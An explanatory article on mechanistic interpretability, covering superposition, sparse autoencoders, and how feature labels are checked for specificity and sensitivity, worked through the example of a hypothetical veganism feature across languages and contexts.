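# Can interpretable features show a language model linking abstract concepts across languages and contexts?

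## What is a feature, and what would it mean for one to link ideas?

Large language models are neural networks that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Inside, they consist of long lists of numbers, and training, not an engineer, determines what those numbers stand for. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what they mean. Researchers have learned to break a model's internal numbers into components called features, many of which match an idea that a person would recognise. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found such features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. One responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, another to mistakes in computer code. Some respond to the same idea in several languages and in images.

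A bridge is a fairly easy case because it has a name and a place. Veganism is harder because it covers a diet, a refusal to wear leather and an objection to how farms treat animals, and writing on these subjects doesn't share much vocabulary. A model that only matched words could not connect an egg-free cake recipe to a complaint about leather car seats. If a model's features connect them, that is some evidence that the model represents the idea as well as the words. How strong that evidence is depends on what a feature is and what "connect" means.

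### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks each token up in a table and gets a vector, an ordered list of numbers. That vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward part, which researchers also call an MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on one token at a time. Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds something to it, so that, as *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) sets out, the vector after layer $l$ is the vector after the layer before, plus two contributions:

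$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

Here $a^{l}$ comes from attention and $m^{l}$ from the MLP. This running vector, which every layer reads from and adds to, is the residual stream, and each token has its own. After the last layer the model converts the vector at the current position into a probability for every token that could come next. The numbers that a model computes along the way for a given token are its activations. (The same word also covers how strongly a feature responds at that token.)

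In the sentence "She gave up cheese last year, and then her leather boots," the vector for "boots" starts out depending on that word and its position. By the middle of the model, attention can have added material from "gave up", "cheese" and "leather", and the vector may then carry information about avoiding animal products, which the word "boots" alone does not convey. Templeton and colleagues took their activations from halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet because they expected to find abstract features there.

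### Why single neurons are hard to read

A single neuron, one of the units inside an MLP, usually doesn't correspond to a single concept. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a small one-layer model with 512 neurons and found a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call a neuron like this polysemantic.

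The usual explanation is superposition. A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction (a particular mixture of neurons) rather than its own neuron. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced this effect in a tiny network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When all the features were usually present, the network stored only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

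Packing features this way causes interference. Directions that are not at right angles overlap, so one active feature makes its neighbours look faintly active. Rare features seldom occur together, which limits the interference. Most text never mentions veganism, for example, so a model can store the concept this way with little interference. Having many dimensions also helps. A space of $n$ dimensions holds only $n$ directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how far results from their toy networks carry over to real ones.

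Superposition is probably not the only reason a neuron responds to unrelated features. Bricken and colleagues imagined a network with a single on-off neuron and four features that never occur together, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the prediction loss, which training reduces, is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3$, about 0.8. If it fires for two unrelated features, the loss is $\ln 2$, about 0.7. Training therefore favors firing for two features, even though no features are in superposition.

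Recent work also suggests that neurons are easier to interpret than they had seemed. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that a neuron's strongest activations are about as easy to interpret as those of a learned feature, and that its mixed meanings appear when one samples its full range of activations. In the later layers of most of the open models they examined, about half or more of all feature activity came from learned features that closely copy one neuron. Templeton and colleagues had found little of this in Claude 3 Sonnet, where even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less for 82% of the features they sampled. The results may differ because Templeton and colleagues studied the residual stream at the model's midpoint, while Shabalin and Piotrowski studied MLPs and found that neuron-like features only become common from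 about halfway through a model. Studying an abstract concept in the middle layers still seems to require a method that can find directions.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Looking for directions only makes sense if concepts are represented as directions, an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reduces it to two claims. The first is that concepts combine by addition, so a text about two ideas produces a vector that contains the sum of their directions. The second is that a concept's intensity is how far the vector extends along that concept's direction. The best-known illustration comes from older word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

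That sort of arithmetic is less reliable than its reputation. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026), one well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one test but under 30% in a larger one. The strong form of the hypothesis is that every feature is a straight direction. This is false for some models, in which researchers have found days of the week and months of the year laid out in a circle. The weak form, that some features are directions, has plenty of support, but Lee and colleagues object that it can't be refuted, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample was not among the "some". They propose replacing it with claims about one feature, in one model, at one layer, on one set of texts. The claim that a given model has a veganism direction at its middle layer fits that format quite well.

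Choosing a concept in advance can hide how a model represents something. In one case, a small model learned from records of the board game Othello, and researchers used a simple linear probe to read the colour of each piece from its activations. The probe was right 62 to 75% of the time. When they looked for "my piece" and "your piece" instead of white and black, it was right 99% of the time. The model did represent the board linearly, but in terms of whose piece it was rather than its colour. Similarly, a model might have a clean direction for avoiding animal products for any reason, including allergy and religion, but none that matches the English word "veganism".

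There is no agreed definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three: any function of the input, any property that a human could understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They leaned towards the last, though they admitted that it was slightly circular. Sharkey and colleagues still listed the question as open in 2025. For most purposes, the working definition used in experiments is enough: a feature is a direction in a model's activations, found by a method such as a sparse autoencoder, that often matches a recognisable concept.

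### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

The residual stream has no neurons of its own, and there is no particular reason to expect any single coordinate to mean something. One could rotate the whole space, undo the rotation in the weights that follow, and have a model that behaves identically with different coordinates. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can supply directions to inspect instead. It is a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active features out of a very large learned set, called its dictionary.

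An SAE has two parts. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, the encoder takes an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ and computes a strength for each feature $i$:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{w}^{\text{enc}}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{\text{enc}}_i\right)$$

The dot product measures how far $\mathbf{x}$ points along the feature's encoder weights, the bias $b^{\text{enc}}_i$ shifts the threshold, and ReLU turns every negative result into zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector by adding up the feature directions $\mathbf{w}^{\text{dec}}_i$, each in proportion to its strength:

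$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{w}^{\text{dec}}_i$$

$F$ is the number of features in the dictionary. Training adjusts all the weights and biases to make this loss small, on average over a great many activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert \mathbf{w}^{\text{dec}}_i \rVert$$

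The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original and the copy. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which grows with feature activity and is weighted by $\lambda$. The penalty includes the length of the decoder direction because the SAE could otherwise reduce the penalty by using tiny strengths and making up for them with very long directions.

The vector has far fewer entries than the millions of feature strengths we want to work out from it, so infinitely many sets of strengths would fit. Finding the right set is feasible only because nearly all the strengths should be zero.

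For example, suppose three features in two dimensions have the directions (1, 0) for a vegan diet, (0, 1) for leather and (−0.6, −0.8) for factory farming. Each direction has length 1. Let the encoder use the same numbers as the decoder, with the biases set to zero and $\lambda$ set to 0.1.

A text deals with the diet at strength 2 and with leather at strength 1, so its activation is (2, 1). The encoder computes 2 for diet and 1 for leather. For farming it computes (−0.6 × 2) + (−0.8 × 1) = −2, which ReLU turns into zero. The decoder adds 2 × (1, 0) and 1 × (0, 1) and recovers (2, 1) exactly, so the error is zero. The penalty is 0.1 × 3, so the loss is 0.3.

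Setting all three features to 5 also rebuilds the vector exactly, because the sum is (5 − 3, 5 − 4), or (2, 1). But the penalty rises to 0.1 × 15, or 1.5. The sparsity term adds this penalty to steer training towards the solution with two active features rather than the one with all three.

A text about the diet at strength 2 and farming at strength 1 has the activation (2 − 0.6, −0.8), or (1.4, −0.8). The encoder computes 1.4 for diet, −0.8 for leather and −0.2 for farming, then sets the two negative values to zero. The rebuilt vector is (1.4, 0), with a squared error of 0.64 and a total loss of 0.78. The farming feature is inactive even though the text is partly about farming, because its direction partly cancels the one for diet. Training would adjust the weights and biases to make such misses rarer, and real models have far more than two dimensions, but an inactive feature still doesn't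 prove that the concept is absent.

### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet, and since

Bricken and colleagues showed in 2023 that the method worked on their one-layer model, but not whether it would work on a large one. Templeton and colleagues showed in May 2024 that it did, using three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 features. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

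Fewer than 300 active features out of 34 million is very sparse, but a token still has dozens or hundreds of active features at once, so no single feature is the whole content of a word. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never became active in a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million live ones. The dictionary also accounts for at least 65% of the variation in the model's activations, so up to 35% may lie outside it, and a search of the features could miss a concept there. The missing variation can matter for performance. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers replaced the activations of OpenAI's GPT-4 with the reconstructions of a 16-million-feature SAE. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

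Several methods have followed SAEs. A transcoder uses sparse features to imitate what an MLP does to its input, whereas an SAE reconstructs a set of activations (*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, 2024). A crosscoder can reconstruct the activations of many layers together. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. When it replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model, the most likely next token matched the original model's on about half of the test prompts. They used these features to build attribution graphs, which map how features influence each other and the output on one prompt. The early graphs did not explain why attention moves information from one token to another, and Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) added a way to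 do so in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. Anthropic has released tools that let anyone make attribution graphs for popular open models and explore them on the website Neuronpedia (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025).

### Three things "linking" can mean

People who say that a feature links ideas may be referring to quite different findings, and it is easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of another.

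Saying that a feature links ideas across languages may mean that the same concept activates it in several languages. An English paragraph on why someone became vegan and its Korean translation have the same meaning but use different scripts, so if both activate the feature, shared letters cannot be the reason. The sharing can also be partial. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that directions can drift across languages. A model could have similar but not identical directions for a concept in English and Korean.

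They may instead mean that one concept activates the feature in several forms. Veganism, for example, can appear as an instance (a menu with no animal products), a discussion (an essay on the ethics of eating eggs), or an image without words (a photograph of a protest outside a slaughterhouse). The kind of material can change without the language changing.

In the most ambitious sense, a feature links different ideas that belong together. A diet, a leather jacket and a factory farm are not translations or examples of one another, but they are connected by a reason, roughly that people should not use animals in these ways. A feature active on all three might track that reason, or it might equally track a topic, since the three often appear on the same web pages. Telling these apart requires texts that cover the topic without the reason, such as a trade magazine for tanners. The link may also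 be spread across several narrower features with similar directions, and a larger dictionary tends to split broad features into narrow ones.

### Four claims about a veganism feature

Whichever kind of link is in question, a researcher with a candidate feature can claim more or less about it.

1. The feature responds to the concept. Some texts about veganism make it active.
2. It responds to little else. When it is active, veganism is reliably present. This is specificity.
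3. It responds wherever the concept appears, whatever the wording, language or form. This is sensitivity.
4. The model uses it. Changing the feature changes what the model writes, in a way that fits the concept.

The opening claim needs hardly any evidence. Among millions of features, some will be active on any vegan recipe, including features for recipes, lists of ingredients and perhaps cashews. Requiring a feature to be specific to the concept rules out most of these, and researchers can check specificity by scoring the texts on which the feature is active.

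Sensitivity is harder to establish. Templeton and colleagues said they had more trouble measuring it, partly because it is hard to produce a fair sample of text about a concept, and partly because a feature may represent something narrower than its label. A feature labelled "veganism" that really tracks vegan restaurants would score well on specificity but fail to activate on a debate about whether vegans should wear wool. A feature active on all writing about food would have the opposite problem, since it would activate on every vegan recipe but a researcher could learn almost nothing from it. The claims about languages and about forms are both claims about sensitivity, because they concern whether a feature still activates when the same concept appears in a different language or form.

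Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation, which is a relation between the input and the activations, from its use, which is a relation between the activations and the output. A concept can be readable in a model's activations even if the later layers don't use it, and example texts can't show whether they do. To find out, researchers have to intervene by setting the feature high or low and observing what the model writes. This is a fairly good test for features from an SAE because, as Bricken and colleagues point out, an SAE is trained only on the activations and not on their effect on the output. If a feature picked out by its response to vegan texts also pushes the model towards writing about veganism, the training method did not build in that agreement.

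## How is a veganism feature found, and how is its label checked?

Training an SAE produces a dictionary of thousands or millions of directions, which are numbered but unlabeled. To find the one for veganism, a researcher usually runs text about veganism through the model and lists the features that respond most strongly. The researcher then reads other text that activates those features, looks at which output tokens they promote, has a language model write a label, and scores the label. None of these steps is difficult, but a feature can pass most of them and still represent something slightly different, such as healthy eating.

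### Searching the dictionary

In the simplest search, a researcher enters a single prompt, such as "She gave up cheese last year, and then her leather boots," and lists the features with the highest activations on "boots". The list usually mixes features for different things. When Templeton and colleagues did this for the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five strongest features were one for the bridge itself, one for the word "bridge" in several languages, one for phrases containing "Golden Gate", one for "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and one for famous landmarks. For "boots", the list could well include features for footwear, the end of a clause and giving things up.

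To narrow the list, Templeton and colleagues kept only the features that were active on every prompt in a set. They often added "negative" prompts on which the feature had to stay inactive. For veganism, the positive prompts might be a recipe with oat milk, a complaint about leather car seats and a leaflet against battery cages. The negative prompts would share the incidental details: a recipe with cow's milk, a car advertisement and a leaflet about recycling.

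A handful of prompts is enough to find a candidate feature but not to confirm it, because with so many features, some can match by chance. Suppose that each feature in a dictionary of 16,384 had a one-half probability of responding to any prompt, regardless of its content. The chance that a given feature would be active on five positive prompts and inactive on five negative ones is $(1/2)^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024, so about 16 features would pass by chance. Real features don't respond at random, and most respond to far fewer than half of all prompts, but the prompts used to pick a feature still can't count as evidence for it.

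One could instead skip the dictionary and take the veganism direction to be the average activation on the positive prompts minus the average on the negative ones. Templeton and colleagues tried this for a few concepts, using the same one or two examples that had led them to the corresponding features. They could not interpret any of the resulting directions from the text that activated them most. They said the method might work better with more examples, which seems likely.

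### Reading examples and promoted tokens

After finding a candidate feature, researchers check what else activates it. Templeton and colleagues took their text examples from the Pile and Common Crawl, two large public collections. They looked at the passages that activated the feature most strongly and at random passages from evenly spaced bands of activation between zero and the maximum.

The check includes random passages because the strongest examples tend to make a feature look more specific than it is. Nearly all the strongest activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature were references to the bridge, but the weaker ones included other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. A transit infrastructure feature responded strongly to trains, ferries and tunnels, but also weakly to mechanics' instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. A veganism feature might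 have twenty top examples that all mention vegans, and many weaker ones about gluten-free bread, Lent and halal menus.

Such a tail could have several causes. The strength of an activation may reflect how confident the model is that the concept is present, or how central an example is. The SAE may have separated the features badly, neighbouring directions may interfere, or the label may be slightly wrong. Templeton and colleagues were not too concerned about very weak activations, since the largest ones have the most effect on what the model writes, and setting the smallest to zero can improve specificity without making the reconstruction much worse. That is reasonable for showing that a feature has a clear meaning, but less so for showing that it links ideas. If vegan recipes activate a feature strongly and texts about leather and factory farms activate it only weakly, this approach would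 discount the evidence for the link.

The promoted tokens offer a different sort of check. At the end of its computation, a model scores every token $t$ in its vocabulary by comparing the residual stream with a vector $\mathbf{u}_t$ for that token. One can make the same comparison with the feature's decoder direction:

$$s_{i,t} = \mathbf{w}^{\text{dec}}_i \cdot \mathbf{u}_t$$

A large positive $s_{i,t}$ means that feature $i$ directly raises the score of token $t$ when active. The calculation uses no example text, so it is partly independent of a label written from examples. But it leaves out everything that later layers do with the feature, so it is more reliable near the end of a model than near the beginning. The size of $s_{i,t}$ also depends on the model, so a value of 1.3 in one model can't be compared with 0.3 in another.

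### Writing a label and scoring it

There are too many features for people to read examples of each one, so most labels come from automated interpretation. Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing features, has 8.6 million single neurons from nine models and 1.3 million explanations from the community, according to a November 2026 post on its blog, *The Residual Stream*. Researchers at OpenAI introduced the standard method for labeling neurons in 2023. A language model reads passages with the activation marked on each token and writes a description. Another model predicts the activations on new passages from the description alone, and the score reflects how well the predictions match the actual activations.

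Templeton and colleagues used this method to compare 100 randomly chosen features with 100 randomly chosen neurons. Claude 3 Opus wrote the explanations and made the predictions. The features were significantly more interpretable on average. The team also read random samples of 50 features and 50 neurons and reached the same conclusion, because the neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts. The gap might have been smaller if they had tested only the strongest activations, where Shabalin and Piotrowski found little difference.

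To measure specificity, Templeton and colleagues also had Claude 3 Opus rate individual activations. It read a feature's proposed description and a passage with the activating text highlighted, then gave a score from 0 to 3. The right-hand column shows invented examples for a feature labeled "veganism".

| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The description is irrelevant to the whole passage | The highlighted word is "deductible", in a tax form |
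| 1 | It is related to the passage, but only vaguely or not near the highlighted text | The highlighted word is "parking", in a review that praises the vegan menu earlier on |
| 2 | It is loosely related to the highlighted text, or related to the text near it | The highlighted word is "gluten-free", next to "vegan" on a menu |
| 3 | It cleanly identifies the highlighted text | The highlighted words are "no animal products of any kind" |

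The researchers scored roughly 1,000 activations for each of four features, which represented the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure, and checked some of the ratings by hand. Strong activations all fitted the descriptions well, and the scores fell as the activations got weaker. The researchers chose these features because they were easy to interpret, so the results don't show how a typical feature would score. They also applied the rubric to random features and to random neurons from the previous layer, and found the features significantly more specific.

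The rubric can give a vague label a high score, which is a particular problem for abstract concepts. "Food and ways of living" fairly describes nearly any text on which a veganism feature is active, so a rater who sees only those texts has little reason to mark it down. Predicting activations on new text is a stricter test, because a vague label leads the predicting model to expect activity where there is none. However, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cautions that even a label with a good score may fail when the data change. A label that predicts a feature's behaviour on English web pages could fail on Korean ones without any sign of this in its score.

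### Does the feature respond whenever it should?

These checks all start from text on which the feature is already active, so they can't show how often it is inactive on text about veganism. Templeton and colleagues struggled to measure this property, called sensitivity, and left the problem to future work.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) avoid part of the problem in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short passages that activated it and asked for ten more that shared whatever the examples had in common. A feature's sensitivity is the fraction of the new passages that activate it. Because the procedure uses no label, a low score can't be the result of a bad label. In early trials, adding an automatically generated description to the prompt made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because the descriptions were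 sometimes too general.

They applied this to a dictionary of about a million features for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Most features did well, but of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Eight never activated on the new text, though for three of those the reason may be that the passages began with the relevant words, with no context before them. People who didn't know where each passage came from rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of those that did activate it, so poor generated text doesn't explain most of the failures.

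Of the 1,347 features tested, 82 (about 6%) had poor sensitivity, but the problem may be more common among features that weren't tested. Tian and colleagues kept only features that appeared often enough and that still responded to at least 90% of their own examples after these were trimmed to ten tokens on either side. This removed about four fifths of the 10,000 features sampled. In a separate set of 112 smaller dictionaries, average sensitivity was 0.83 before the trimming rule and 0.98 after it. Features for abstract ideas may be especially likely to need more than ten tokens of preceding text, since a reader may not know that a passage objects to the wool trade, for example, until its third sentence.

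Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from between 0.92 and 0.94 with about 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 with a million. The team found the same trend in all seven types of SAE it examined. One known cause is absorption, in which a general feature stays inactive because a more specific one activates instead. A mathematics feature may not activate on a passage about algebra if the dictionary also has an algebra feature. Similarly, a general veganism feature might not activate on a passage about vegan baking.

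This method tests whether a feature responds to passages like its usual examples, which is narrower than testing whether it links a concept across languages and contexts. GPT-4.1-mini had instructions not to introduce kinds of variation that the examples lacked. If a feature's 15 examples were all English restaurant reviews, the new passages would be too, and the feature could score 100% even if it never responded to an essay on leather or a page of Korean. Testing whether a feature covers a concept requires someone to define the concept independently of those examples and write passages to match.

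### Public features for veganism and leather

The text of *Scaling Monosemanticity* does not mention a veganism feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, but anyone can inspect candidate features in open models. Neuronpedia has pages for features from Gemma-2-2B, GPT-2 small (a 2019 OpenAI model) and Llama-3.1-8B (from Meta). For each feature, the table gives one machine-written label, some of the tokens the feature promotes most, and its density, which is the share of tokens on which it is active.

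| Model and layer | Label | Promoted tokens | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 1 | "references to veganism and vegan food" | vegan, vegetarian, istani, Nadu | 0.010% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 2 | "terms related to veganism and plant-based diets" | vegan, Nadu, istani, ohydrate | 0.010% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 5 | "terms related to vegan and plant-based dietary practices" | vegan, vegetarian, gluten | 0.494% |
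| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | "references to vegan and vegetarian food options" | vegan, vegetarian, alternative | 0.175% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | "issues related to vegetarianism and veganism" | animal, vegan, vegetarian, plant | 0.120% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 21 | "mentions of ethical concerns and practices related to animal-derived products" | leather, raw, hides, suede | 0.034% |

The GPT-2 features show how noisy promoted tokens can be in a model's early layers. At layer 1, Neuronpedia lists "vegan" first and "vegetarian" second, followed by fragments such as "istani" and "Nadu", which look like the ends of "Pakistani" and "Tamil Nadu", along with "ohydrate" and "iterranean". Its list for layer 2 is much the same. It is safer to attribute most of the fragments to the ten or so layers that the calculation skips than to a link with South Indian vegetarian cooking or the Mediterranean diet.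 The layer 1 list also contains "nesday" and "issan", presumably from "Wednesday" and "Nissan", which have no obvious link to veganism.

A feature's density, the share of tokens on which it is active, helps check the labels of the Gemma features. The layer 5 feature on Neuronpedia is active on about one token in 200 (0.5%) in a sample of general text that includes computer code and academic papers. That much of the text is unlikely to be about plant-based diets. The dictionary has 16,384 features, of which 68 are active on an average token, so the average density is 68/16,384, or about 0.42%. A feature for a niche subject should be well below that, but this one is above it. Either it responds weakly to a lot of other text or its label is too narrow. Its promoted tokens include "gluten", which suggests that it covers special diets in general.

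The layer 13 feature on Neuronpedia is about a third as dense as the average feature in its dictionary. Its promoted tokens include "alternative" and "alternatives". These fit a label about food options, and would also suit a sentence about butter substitutes.

The most promising candidate is feature 1538 in layer 20. It is active on about one token in 830, and it promotes "animal" most strongly, ahead of "vegan". This could reflect the wider link, since a feature purely about food might be expected to promote "recipe" or "tofu" first. But phrases such as "animal products" and "animal rights" are common in any writing about vegans, so a late-layer feature that helps predict the next word would promote "animal" even without that link.

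Neuronpedia gives this feature two further labels from other models, "Veganism and vegetarianism" and "plant-based food and lifestyles". The three labels differ in scope: "lifestyles" could cover clothing and "issues" could cover ethics, while "plant-based food" covers neither. All three also allow for vegetarians, who may eat cheese and wear leather. The name of the method used for the two newer labels suggests that the labelling model saw the promoted tokens as well as the examples. If so, the agreement between those labels and the tokens is not extra evidence that the labels are right.

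None of the labels for the Gemma features mentions leather, wool, farming or any language. The features' ten most promoted tokens are all English, although "vegan" is also a German word. The labels can't show whether any of these features responds to Korean text or to an argument about wool.

The Llama feature, number 15247, shows the risk of trusting a label alone. Its label suggests that it is the missing feature for the ethics of using animals. The promoted tokens that Neuronpedia lists are "leather", "hides", "suede" and "saddle", which suggest leather as a material, and "ivor", which might come from "ivory" or "herbivore". None of them concerns ethics. Perhaps a few of the feature's strongest examples came from articles about cruelty-free fashion, and the labelling model described the subject of those articles instead of what activates the feature. Or the label may be right about what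 activates the feature, while the promoted tokens reflect the words that usually follow. Scores on the 0–3 rubric might not distinguish these possibilities, because "practices related to animal-derived products" also fairly describes a page about saddle care.

### Describing the whole activation in plain English

A newer method avoids labelling single features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train a language model to describe an entire activation vector in ordinary text. Since nobody knows for certain what an activation contains, there is no answer key. Instead, a second model reads the description and tries to rebuild the vector from it. If $h$ is the activation, $z$ the description and $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ the rebuilt vector, training reduces the average of

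$$\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2$$

This works like an SAE, but with a paragraph of English in place of the list of active features. Both models start as copies of the one under study. Their training begins with summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of the text leading up to each activation. After this stage, the descriptions typically account for 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning then raises this to 60 to 80% in the three Claude models the team evaluated.

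Lin and Chanin introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a May 2026 post on Neuronpedia's blog. Neuronpedia's demo of the same name (2026) lets visitors try it on layer 41 of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model and layer 53 of a 70-billion-parameter Llama. A researcher could enter the sentence about cheese and boots and check whether the description at "boots" mentions avoiding animal products. This could work even if the model has no single feature for the idea, or if the dictionary missed it.

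The descriptions contain some false claims about the text the model has read, and *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the rate of false claims does not fall with training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that these claims are usually right about the theme but wrong about the details. For example, the description of a passage on a royal dynasty might name a king who isn't in the passage. Claims that recur across several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) developed extensions that reduce the number of false claims, but they also found that long training can harm performance on some of their tests.

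Getting the theme right is not enough here, though it is for most purposes, because the important distinctions are between neighbouring themes. If a recipe leaves out eggs because of an allergy, a description that says "vegan baking" has the theme roughly right but adds veganism as the reason, which is what a test of the link should detect. The practice on summaries may make this worse, since a model that has learned to write plausible summaries could fill in the usual reason for leaving out eggs whether or not the activation contained it. These descriptions are probably best used to suggest hypotheses that are then tested with features and controls.

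### When no feature turns up

The search sometimes finds nothing. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. They entered a phrase naming the concept, took the five most active features on the last token, had Claude 3 Sonnet explain each one, and asked a person whether any explanation singled out the concept. The standard was fairly strict. For Richard Feynman, the explanation "mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would not have counted, but it would just have passed with "especially" in place of "such as".

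Whether a concept had its own feature depended heavily on how common it was. The team checked between 100 and 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and found that larger dictionaries had features for rarer concepts. A dictionary was more likely than not to include a concept once its frequency passed a threshold slightly below one over the number of live features in the dictionary. For the largest dictionary, that threshold is a little less than one mention in 12 million tokens. A concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with roughly a billion live features.

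The rule comes from Claude 3 Sonnet and may not hold for a dictionary of 16,384 features in another model. If it does hold, a concept would have to appear about once in every 16,000 tokens to have an even chance of getting its own feature. The word "vegan" is surely rarer than that in general text. A small dictionary would therefore probably have one feature for vegan, vegetarian and plant-based food together rather than one for veganism alone, and the labels at layers 5, 13 and 20 fit this.

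A dictionary with a million features is more likely to have one for veganism itself. But Tian and colleagues measured lower sensitivity in larger dictionaries, so that feature is also more likely to miss some of the text it should respond to.

A missing feature also does not prove that the concept is missing from the model, because several features may represent it jointly. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to identify New York City. Features for "avoids", "animal products" and "on principle" could similarly combine to represent veganism.

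### A test for the wider link

Templeton and colleagues tested the label of their code error feature on several kinds of text. The feature responded to a misspelt variable name in Python and to similar bugs in two other programming languages. To check whether it was just a feature for typos, they tried typos in English prose, and it stayed inactive. They then tried code with no typo but a different fault, such as division by zero, and it responded again. Each test ruled out another explanation, which more examples of the same kind could not have done.

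A test for veganism can follow the same pattern. It needs passages on four subjects: a vegan diet, the refusal to use leather or wool, objections to how farms treat animals, and the general ethical case for veganism. Twenty passages on each subject in each of three languages, English, Spanish and Korean, would give 240 in total. Half should contain the word "vegan" or its translation, and half should express the idea without it. Native speakers should write the passages, because translations from English would carry over English phrasing. Readers who don't know the results should confirm that the passages without the word still express the idea.

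Another 240 passages serve as controls, 20 in each language for each of four subjects:

- cattle farming, described neutrally, as in a report on feed prices
- the leather trade, such as a guide to tanning
- ordinary vegetable recipes
- egg-free recipes for people with allergies

The passages should be about the same length, because a longer passage gives a feature more chances to respond. They should open with a sentence or two of neutral text, since Tian and colleagues found that features failed more often when the relevant words came near the beginning. The researcher should ignore activations on the opening token, because several features respond strongly to it whatever follows. The researcher should also use other text to set the level at which a feature counts as active, before looking at the results.

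Suppose a feature is active on 150 of the 240 veganism passages and on 30 of the 240 controls. These numbers, and all the others in this example, are invented. Its sensitivity is 150/240, or 62.5%, and its specificity is 150/180, or about 83%. (Statisticians call this precision. In medicine, "specificity" means something else, the share of healthy people whom a test correctly clears.)

The 83% figure depends on half of the passages being about veganism, a far higher share than in ordinary text. Suppose one passage in 1,000 on the web is about veganism. A million passages would then include 1,000 about it, and the feature would be active on 625 of them. If it were also active on 0.1% of the other 999,000, that would add 999 false alarms, and its specificity would be 625/1,624, or 38%. It is therefore better to measure specificity on activations sampled from ordinary text, as Templeton and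 colleagues did with their 1,000 activations per feature. The controls are still useful for showing what sort of mistakes the feature makes.

The overall sensitivity hides a good deal too. The 150 active passages might divide up like this:

| Subject (invented numbers) | With the word "vegan" | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Diet | 30 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Leather and wool | 28 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Farming | 25 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
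| Ethics | 25 of 30 | 6 of 30 |

This feature responds to vegan food and to the word "vegan". It is active on only 16 of the 90 passages (18%) that discuss leather, farming or ethics without using the word, and with a sample that small the true rate could easily be anywhere from 10% to 26%. A plain search for the word would have found 120 of the 240 passages, so the only evidence that the feature responds to more than vocabulary is the 42 passages where it is active without the word, and 26 of those are about food. If the 30 mistakes were 18 allergy recipes, 9 vegetable recipes, 2 passages on cattle and 1 on leather, they would support the same conclusion. A fair label would be "vegan and egg-free food, and the word 'vegan'".

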